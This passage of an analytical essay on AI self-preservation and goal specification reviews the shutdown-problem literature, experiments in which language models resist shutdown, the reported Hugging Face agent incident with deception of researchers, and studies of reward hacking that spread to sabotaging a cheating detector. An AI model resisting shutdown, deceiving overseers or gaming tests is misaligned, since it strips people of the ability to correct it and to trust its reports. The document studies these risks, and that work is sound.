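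In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that ordinary requests can give an agent much of the reason to accept shutdown that it has in the off-switch game. He describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner says so. A request to shut down can similarly change what an agent prefers, partly because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad uses this against a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it prefers what it could achieve by staying on. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would violate that assumption. Neither the theorem nor Thorstad's reply establishes how much future agents will care about such wishes.

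Another proposal is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had, without favouring longer games over shorter ones. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent reach far more coins, a fully neutral agent still presses it only half the time.

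### From one goal to any goal

The coffee robot example covers only one goal. Warnings about future AI usually rely on a broader claim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Survival, resources and a few other things would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Thorstad (2026) denies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the second half of this claim follows from the first. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the coffee model, other such values raise c. The coffee robot loses so little by prevention because Russell gave it nothing else to care about. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*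 that the argument needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines whether self-preservation would appear without being built in, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow proves that in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Some desires make the usual instrumental goals a waste of time. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind would delay the milk.

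Gallow finds three biases in Sia, a hypothetical agent: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. To illustrate the third, suppose that Sia sees one of five prizes each day, knows what they all are, and can take only one. The chance that the first is her favourite is one in five, so there is an 80% chance that she waits. This bias may favour staying alive, but Gallow shows that it can also favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and choose again if she survives. If she sticks to her plans, she will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

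*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of what Gallow attacks. A surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it can do many other things as well. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Gallow's roulette example is compatible with this, because there the safe option ends the game and so brings no extra choices. The two arguments differ mainly in what an agent must give up to survive. Tarsney's applies when the agent gives up nothing, and he admits that real choices nearly always involve giving something up. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The prediction improves for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that would help with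 nearly any goal.

Theorems about "most" goals have a similar weakness. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards, states that keep more options open tend to be better. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads to no others, so most agents avoid it. Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep, that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will choose to enter it. Either agents are that easy to distract, and the danger has a simple remedy, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second is more plausible, since a robot trained to fetch coffee has no reason to value a thousand ways of counting sheep more than one.

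The bias Gallow describes towards keeping one's desires poses a difficulty for LeCun, who relies on people being able to correct a machine's objective when something goes wrong. A coffee robot that expects its owner to reprogram it to make tea can also expect to deliver less coffee. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

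These criticisms don't affect the coffee robot's inequality, which concerns a known goal rather than random ones, but they do limit what anyone can predict from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving an incentive without assuming any distribution of goals, but concedes that knowing the direction without the magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Predicting what a particular agent will do would require knowing p, c and everything else the agent values.

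Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further and rejects the argument's account of reasoning. She told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that if someone asks you for a cup of coffee, you don't try to acquire all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop you. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone makes an agent single-minded, but a weaker one to the coffee robot argument, since a person fetching coffee does look both ways before crossing the road. People stop at such modest precautions because they care about many other things, which is Thorstad's point about the bank.

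Mitchell agrees with the writer Ted Chiang that fears of a ruthless AI are modelled on corporations, which pursue shareholder value regardless of the harm. Russell used the same comparison to support those fears, arguing in 2019 that fossil-fuel companies had maximised a fixed objective and outwitted everyone else, although nobody designed them to endanger humanity. Both therefore accept that a single-minded maximiser would be dangerous, but how closely AI agents resemble one remains an open question.

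### What language-model agents have done

When LeCun debated Russell, he could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, meaning that it could find new strategies for an objective in the real world. Language-model agents now carry out multi-step tasks and can reason about an approaching shutdown, so researchers can test how the agents respond to it.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that several sometimes resisted a shutdown that would interrupt a simple task. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not told to allow shutdown. Telling them to allow it in the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell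 to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. This seems to conflict with Thorstad's figure of 2%. The most likely explanation is that the instruction was in a different position in each case.

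Thorstad doubts that these results reveal much about catastrophic risk. The experiments used only one type of task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. These are fair reasons not to extrapolate to a catastrophe, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether self-preservation can appear without a survival drive, for which a simple maths task is enough.

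A team at Google DeepMind, which makes one of the models, offered a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The team argues that the models' instructions to finish the task and to allow shutdown conflicted, and that it wasn't clear which took priority. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of a similar test. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied immediately in 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions asked it to comply, and to 100% when they made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task. The team counted any hesitation as non-compliance, so the model did not necessarily resist in all of the other 93% of runs in the first version.

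Gemini still complied in 100% of runs when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. It also complied in 100% of runs when the shutdown came after the task was finished, even without the clarified instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied fully in the same conditions, over 500 runs each. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, o4-mini's resistance fell from about 15% to zero over 100 runs with each set of instructions.

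These findings are evidence against a strong survival drive in the models tested, all from 2025. They fit the coffee robot example well. A model that resists shutdown while it has a task, and stops resisting once the task is done, behaves as Russell's inequality predicts and as LeCun said it would. The clarified instructions work like the penalty d, which supports LeCun's view that a safeguard can remove the incentive. But the first instruction to allow shutdown was fairly plain and still failed in some runs. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the improved wording would work everywhere.

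In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, a reader and one of its authors disagreed about how much this matters. The reader argued that models may see that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions, in which case each new harmful shortcut would need its own prohibition. The author distinguished between avoiding shutdown to finish the current task and a general tendency, learned in training, to avoid shutdown whatever the task. The experiments show models avoiding shutdown to finish a task, but give little evidence of the general tendency. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* expects the task-driven behavior to develop gradually into the general tendency. If so, later models should begin to resist shutdown even when they have no unfinished work, which researchers can check.

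Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports similar behaviour in a physical robot. A language model controlling a robot dog on patrol in a room acted to prevent shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to show whether the physical robot resisted less often than the simulated one. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it. Shutdown would have ended the patrol, so the model again had a task-related reason to resist.

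### LeCun's view of the 2026 incidents

By autumn 2026, LeCun was responding to real incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incidents and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky.

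LeCun may be right about the cause, in which case the incidents are not evidence of a survival drive and better engineering could have prevented them. But this explanation also fits what Russell described in 2019, an agent that causes harm by doing exactly what people asked. That year, LeCun compared safeguards to a car's brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave them out. By his 2026 account, leading laboratories built them badly. This is a bigger problem for his confidence that developers will supply adequate safeguards than for his view of machines.

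### Telling a survival drive from task completion and role-play

A model might also resist shutdown because it is playing a role from its training data, which contain many stories about machines that fight to stay alive. A prompt that resembles the start of such a story may lead the model to continue it. In 2025, Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that he said really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts and found that researchers had told the chatbot that nothing else mattered and that it should achieve its goal at all costs.

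The three explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Survival drive | Task completion | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | Depends on the story |
| A replacement will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Complies | May resist if the prompt reads like a threat |
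| Same task and same shutdown, with the dramatic details removed | No change | No change | Resists less |
| The shutdown threatens another AI system | No reason to resist | Resists only if the task needs that system | May protect the other system |

Google DeepMind ran the first of these tests, and the result favoured task completion as the explanation. It only partly ran the second, because it announced the replacement together with instructions that prioritised shutdown. A fairer version would omit those instructions and promise that the new model would complete the work.

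University of California researchers found that models sometimes acted to preserve other models (described in Fortune, 2026). They suggested that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others. A drive for its own survival wouldn't explain why a model would protect another model.

Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out, because models often suspect that they are in a test. In 33% of the cases where Gemini did not comply immediately, its written reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89% in the smaller number of such cases where it had been warned in advance. These suspicions could also distort the reassuring results, since a model might comply because it thinks it is being tested. Researchers would learn more from undramatic shutdowns during ordinary work, and from models that acquired a goal in training,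 so that the prompt contains no competing instructions.

None of these tests would satisfy Di Paolo, who denies that survival can be a subgoal at all. Whether an AI really has a drive to survive may matter less to the people its actions affect. Mitchell, who sees no will to survive in today's systems, warned that an AI with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

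## What has to be specified when there are no drives

LeCun, Zador and Hawkins expect the people who build intelligent machines to give them safe goals. Hawkins argues that a machine that only models the world is as harmless as a map, and Byrnes largely agrees. But Byrnes points out in *Two Subsystems* that nobody plans to build only a world model. Hawkins wants useful machines, and a world model does nothing useful by itself. It can represent many things a robot might do next without ranking them. Another component has to separate good plans from bad ones, and Byrnes complains that Hawkins says almost nothing about how to build it.

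### The Judge on Mars

Byrnes calls this missing part the Judge. In his review of Hawkins's book, he describes what it would have to do in the construction robots that Hawkins imagines sending to Mars. The robot's learned model generates plans and the Judge scores them. The robot develops plans with high scores and drops those with low ones, much as the old brain in Hawkins's story vetoes the walk past the tigers.

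Byrnes assumes that people would write the Judge as a fairly simple program. If it represented Mars as well as the model does, it would be a second intelligent machine that needed its own motivation, and the builders would face the same problem again. But a simple program can't recognise most of what matters on Mars. Suppose the colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and the robot has none. A Judge that scored only finished colonies would give every idea for finding lubricant a zero, so the robot could not choose between them.

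Byrnes's answer is that value spreads backwards through the robot's plans:

1. The programmers give the Judge a rule that scores a finished colony highly. How to write that rule is an open question.
2. The model imagines an oxygen machine making the colony possible. The Judge stores a good score for the pattern of activity that represents the machine, without any access to what the pattern means.
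3. The model imagines a gear completing the machine, and the Judge stores a good score for the gear.
4. The same happens with the lubricant, so a plan that is likely to produce some now beats a plan that isn't.

This can be illustrated with the discounting used in reinforcement learning, though Byrnes gives no numbers himself. If the colony has a value of 100 and each step back from the colony multiplies the value by 0.9, the oxygen machine has a value of 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73. A working robot would hold many thousands of such values, and its programmers would have written only the colony's. Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar, partly in the basal ganglia.

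### A wrong rule and drifting values

The Judge can fail because its rule is wrong. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company, whose shareholders threaten to sue unless the Judge scores the share price and nothing else. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions. But it keeps learning, until it finds that it could break into the stock exchange and set the price arbitrarily high. People would then try to restore the exchange's computers, so the machine also prepares to stop them. The shareholders wanted a valuable company, and the share price was a good stand-in for that only while honest business was the machine's best way to raise the price.

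Byrnes agrees that nobody should use such a crude rule, and asks what the programmers should write instead. A Judge that doesn't understand the world can only apply a simplified version of what the programmers want, and a capable machine will look for plans that score well under that simplified version.

The Judge can also fail when its rule is perfect, because its stored values may stop matching the rule. Suppose the Mars robots discover a gear that needs no lubricant. Lubricant no longer helps the colony, but its stored value stays at 73 until something corrects it, so the robots may keep collecting lubricant. The machine running the company may have learned in good years that opening new offices raises the share price, and may keep opening them after the market declines. Experience will correct many such errors, but the dangerous ones lead a machine to resist correction.

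Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of drift. Hawkins's book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, which he favours. His old brain rewarded him for things like food, sex and status, and from those rewards he somehow came to value knowledge so highly that he would like to overrule the old brain. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins recommends this to people but doesn't expect a machine to try it on its own Judge.

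These problems need separate remedies. A better rule doesn't stop drift, and more accurate learning makes a bad rule more dangerous because the machine then pursues exactly what the rule rewards.

Developers could also train a neural network to act as the Judge instead of writing a rule. Byrnes is open to this, but asks what they would train it on. They might collect five thousand examples of machines accepting correction and five thousand of machines resisting it. The network would learn some difference between the two sets, but nobody could be sure it was the intended one until the machine met a situation unlike any of the examples. The developers would still have to specify what they want, using examples instead of code.

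### Paying for results

Byrnes sorts the drives (reward terms) that a designer could install into three classes. Class A contains the drives a learner needs to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity. Class B contains the other drives that evolution gave people, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Class C contains any other drive a programmer might invent. Byrnes expects developers to install class A because their machines won't work without it, and then to take the rest from class C because that is easiest.

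Byrnes's standard example from class C is a reward for increasing a bank balance. Its advantages are that a programmer can write it in one line and a machine can measure it exactly. Byrnes says that a random machine-learning researcher forced to build an AI that makes money would put the bank balance in its reward function, and he thinks this would work for a while.

Scoring a machine on its bank balance stops working once the machine is capable enough to discover that it can borrow money. The programmer can fix this by subtracting debts, but the machine could then score even higher by breaking into the bank's website and changing the balance. That needs another fix, and the programmer has to think of each trick before the machine does.

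The early success is part of the danger. A weak machine can't get a loan or break into a bank, so it will look safe and profitable in tests. LeCun replied to Russell that developers correct an objective once they see bad effects. That works as long as the machine is too weak to hide the effects or prevent the correction, which is also when the effects are mild.

The drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants also belongs to class C, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write it. It is so hard to write because, as the Judge shows, "what the supervisor wants" is a learned concept, like the lubricant, and a simple program can't recognise it.

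### Borrowing human instincts

People are intelligent, and most of them don't cheat or kill whenever it would benefit them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes takes this as apparent proof that some reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless, because human social instincts do. He thinks developers should find out how those instincts work and copy the useful parts.

Byrnes also argues that intelligence can't replace these drives. If someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and no answer will persuade you unless it appeals to something you already care about. He thinks the same is true of honesty and fairness. A machine without a drive to care about them could pass an ethics exam and still have no reason to behave well, except when doing so served some other goal.

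It is hard to explain how a fixed instinct could attach to a learned idea. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The shame comes largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem, the main parts of what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. But evolution could not have built the concept of an "admired colleague" into those regions, because people have to learn it.

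Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each assigned to one innate reaction. In the Asterisk essay's example, a baby laughs when something seems slightly dangerous but is basically safe, as when a parent tickles it. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning part of the brain and keeps its connections to those that help it predict laughter. As the child learns more, the useful signals come from increasingly abstract ideas, until a pun or an awkward silence can set off the same reaction as tickling. The Steering Subsystem doesn't need a concept of a pun for this to happen. In the same way, a Judge could respond to ideas it doesn't contain, provided its programmers had chosen the right basic reactions.

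Some findings from animals are consistent with this. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even a tiny brain uses many teaching signals. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and so drive the animal to seek company.

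The songbird is the strongest of these cases because its reward depends on a learned standard. But a song is much easier to compare with a memory than a friendship is, and none of these studies shows what makes one person care about another. Even according to the Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to the theory, its details are incomplete, and testing them would probably require brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years.

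Copying the instincts exactly would also be a mistake, since people feel jealousy and spite as well as sympathy. Byrnes suggests leaving out the jealousy and increasing the sympathy, but he worries that the two might not be separable. An instinct could have spread because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499, in which case no simple principle would explain it and nobody could safely edit it. Developers also don't need class B to build a capable machine, so they have little commercial reason to wait for the neuroscience.

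### Guardrails and maternal instincts

In 2025, Hinton and LeCun both proposed building protective drives directly into machines. Hinton suggested that AI should behave towards people like a mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). A mother is far more intelligent and powerful than her baby, he reasoned, yet the baby largely controls what she does, and if evolution could produce this, perhaps engineers could too.

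LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. He wants to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails, and calls them the AI equivalent of instincts or drives. Like the fixed costs in his 2022 design, these objectives are designed rather than evolved, so his case for safety depends on somebody specifying them correctly.

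A strict guardrail has an advantage over a penalty that trades safety against speed, because it rules out a dangerous plan however much time the plan would save. Suppose the household robot can clear the table in 10 seconds by swinging a knife past a child, or in 30 seconds by taking the long way round. If the designers add a 15-second penalty for swinging the knife, the dangerous plan counts as taking 25 seconds and the robot still chooses it. A strict guardrail removes that plan before the robot compares times. The guardrail still depends on the robot's predictions, because a robot that fails to notice the child will treat the plan as allowed.

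LeCun's examples vary greatly in difficulty. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes him proposing the rule "Don't swing your arm around when people are nearby", especially while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can get close to that with a camera, a distance limit and a cap on the arm's speed. Nobody has a comparable method for empathy or submission, which are the examples that bear on fears about advanced AI. A robot that submits to humans has to decide whose orders count when two people disagree, and whether an order still counts if the robot talked someone into giving it.

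Byrnes raises a further problem with simple safety rules, using the example of a module that stops an AI from copying itself by detecting and blocking any copy of its source code. The module would be useful early in training, when a clumsy system might do damage by accident. But if the finished system had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way around the module, and it would be much more intelligent than the module is. Byrnes still recommends including such modules, but he thinks they will hold against a highly intelligent machine only if the machine also wants them to, in which case it would even repair them when they broke. Designers would therefore still face the original problem of the Judge, which is how to make the machine want this.

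LeCun expects ordinary engineering to be enough. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that such systems will be safe by construction, as airliners are. In October 2026 he told journalists in Seoul that, with proper standards, AI would be safer than building jets (Park Ji-eun, 2026, iNews24). The comparison is harder to accept because he also said there that robots will need to do things nobody has trained them to do. Engineers can test an airliner under nearly all the conditions it will meet, but the guardrails of LeCun's robots would have to work during actions no one had foreseen. Current practice is also a concern, since LeCun himself says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

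At a conference in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton questioned whether the protective drive he had proposed would last in systems able to rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Gallow's result on keeping desires is somewhat reassuring. An agent that cared about people would have a reason not to remove that care, because without it, its later self would protect them less. But the same tendency would preserve a badly copied instinct just as firmly, such as one that protected people by never letting them take risks.

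### A machine that only predicts

If every reward is hard to get right, developers might try to do without one. People have long discussed "tool AI", a system that answers questions or makes predictions but pursues no goals. Bengio is now developing the most detailed version, called Scientist AI. His original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warns that a superhuman system could be a serious danger even if its self-preservation instincts were no stronger than a human's. It suggests a trustworthy non-agentic AI as a safeguard against such systems.

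In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which software first rewrites the training text so that claims become records of who claimed what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record only that the company said this, and the system has to work out separately whether it is true. The aim is for the system to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate it.

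A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after combining its starting assumptions with all the data. A separate program, the scaffold, queries the Predictor and takes any actions. Before each action, it gets the Predictor's estimate of how likely the action is to cause particular harms. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the scaffold does not take the action.

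The main safety rule is that training never scores the Predictor on what its answers cause. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true, they would be rewarding it for causing bank runs. Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data, so an answer's effects can't raise its score. They call this consequence invariance.

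They also prove a limit on the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If we group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is how many times larger training could make that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million, the limit would be one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

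Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a planned disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If an innocent error had a one in ten chance of hiding the danger at each of twelve independent checks, it would get past all of them once in a trillion times. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither has been tested by measurement. Errors may also share a cause, such as a kind of weapon that appears nowhere in the data, in which case twelve checks are little better than one. The result does not cover such gaps in the Predictor's knowledge, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that rewrites the text must achieve, but have not yet supplied a complete algorithm for it.

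Byrnes made his Judge simple because he thought an intelligent one would need its own motivation. But if Bengio is right about Scientist AI, a system can understand the world well enough to recognise a harmful plan and still have no stake in the outcome. Developers could then ask it in plain words whether a plan would injure anyone. They would still have to specify which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept, but listing harms for a system that understands them is much easier than writing a formula for a flourishing Mars colony.

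Several critics doubt that the system would have no goals. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a program which grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it grades highest. This is true, and Bengio's scaffold works in much the same way. The important difference from an agent trained by reward is in how the program learned. A program that grades moves by how often they led to wins in past games was never rewarded for misleading its user, whereas training by reward could favour misleading answers whenever they earned more reward.

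Others doubt that it would be good enough to matter. Byrnes once favoured tool AI but gave it up, partly because he came to think that a system needs rewards to learn strategies for hard problems. Prediction errors can't teach these strategies, because the prediction "I will now split this problem into parts" comes true whenever the system acts on it, even if splitting the problem is a bad idea. Bengio's design may solve this with a component called the Explainer, which generates intermediate ideas, such as a sketch of a proof, for the Predictor to evaluate. Training can favour ideas that help to explain the data without rewarding effects on the world. Nobody has yet shown that this would teach a system to manage a long research project.

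*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a related objection, that a system which never acts can't learn what causes what. Seeing that people with umbrellas get wet doesn't reveal whether umbrellas cause rain. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Bengio's data would include the results of medical trials and other experiments, in which people have already intervened. It is stronger for questions that existing experiments don't answer, because the system would have to wait for someone else to run a new one.

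Byrnes's other reasons are mostly about people. He expects them to want robots and agents, and he fears that while one group perfects a harmless predictor, another will build a system that acts. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, said the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection until recently. Bengio now believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees, but the July 2026 proof doesn't cover such an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research.

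Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from donors. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that by January 2026 he had become more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI's first job will be to monitor other companies' agents and block actions that seem too risky. This is a sensible place to start, because a monitor doesn't have to be better than the agents at their work, and it is useful even if everyone else keeps building agents. But it must understand what the agents are doing, which will become harder as they improve.

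### Goals given in words

Language models seem to avoid this problem, because anyone can tell them what to do in ordinary words. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue on this basis for the safety of agents that reason with a language model and store their goals and plans as sentences. The developer of such an agent doesn't have to translate a goal into a reward function, and can check the plans by reading them. The owner of a household robot could say "clear the table, but leave the jigsaw" without explaining what a jigsaw is or why someone might want to keep it.

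This removes the difficulty that made the Judge hard to write. A programmer can't define a Mars colony for a simple program, but a language model has been trained on text about Mars, colonies and lubricants. Hinton accepts that understanding helps. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagines telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he says, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in.

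But a system can understand what someone meant and still not act on it. Hinton says that current systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being. He cites the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and by his account they also conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done, which nobody had asked them to do. Giving a goal in words solves the problem of stating it, but developers still need the system to pursue only that goal.

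Bengio and colleagues explain why training might add goals that nobody wrote down. A model trained to continue human text learns from people who wanted money, status and survival, and may pick up those aims too. Developers then reward it for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to "care" about the effects of their answers, and gives flattery as one result. Bengio and colleagues add that such a goal might not show in anything the model writes. If so, the developer Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe could read every stored plan and still miss the goal.

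Experiments support part of this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When the requests in the training examples explained that the code was for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was just as insecure.

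*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result with rewards. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This combines both failures of the Judge, since a faulty rule rewarded cheating and the model generalised from cheating to sabotage, which the rule did not cover. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

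Both experiments show that a model can acquire broad tendencies that appear in no instruction. They do not show that ordinary training produces hostile models, because the researchers chose the insecure code and supplied the cheating methods. The results also give Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini some unexpected support. Within each experiment, the model practised the same bad behaviour with different accompanying text, and that text determined whether the behaviour spread. Plain language can therefore shape what a model learns as well as what it does afterwards, but developers have to know which behaviour needs explaining before they train on it.

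In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the field will move from language models back to agents that learn mainly from rewards, and he names LeCun among the few who agree. If he is right, developers will face the problem of the Judge in its original form. They will face a milder version even if he is wrong, because they increasingly train language models with rewards for completed tasks, and each reward needs a rule for what counts as success.

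## Whether learning through a body makes goals easier to state

An owner who tells a household robot to clear the table is relying on "clear" and "table" picking out the same things for the robot as for the owner. Some researchers doubt that a system that has only read about tables can meet this condition. They think an agent has to learn through sensing and acting, which is what embodiment means in this section, and that such an agent would be easier to instruct. Their argument runs as follows:

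1. People can give an agent a goal reliably only if the agent's concepts refer to the right things.
2. Concepts come to refer to things, or an agent comes to grasp their value, through sensing and acting.
3. Embodied learners will therefore understand instructions better than systems trained on text.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since a robot that mistakes clean plates for dirty ones will fail however willing it is. Most of the dispute is about premise 2. The conclusion is modest, because an agent can understand an instruction perfectly and still not carry it out.

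### The dictionary problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. But Harnad thought it impossible to learn a first language this way, and he argued that a computer that only rearranges symbols according to their shapes is in the same position. Its symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who use them.

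His proposed solution starts from the senses. An iconic representation is a sensory copy, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, and it lets a system judge how alike two views are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else the system might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once a system has some words like this, it can learn others from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". The Thousand Brains Project's software, which learns what a cup is by moving sensors over it, is a modern attempt at the sensory part.

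Only some words need to be grounded directly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network and looks for the smallest set of words from which all the others can be learned through definitions alone. If people can learn most of their vocabulary from definitions, a machine with a modest grounded vocabulary could presumably do the same. Harnad argues that language models lack even that. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he compares a language model to a super-dictionary, which can teach new words to people whose basic vocabulary is already grounded but is itself ungrounded.

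### What the kittens learned

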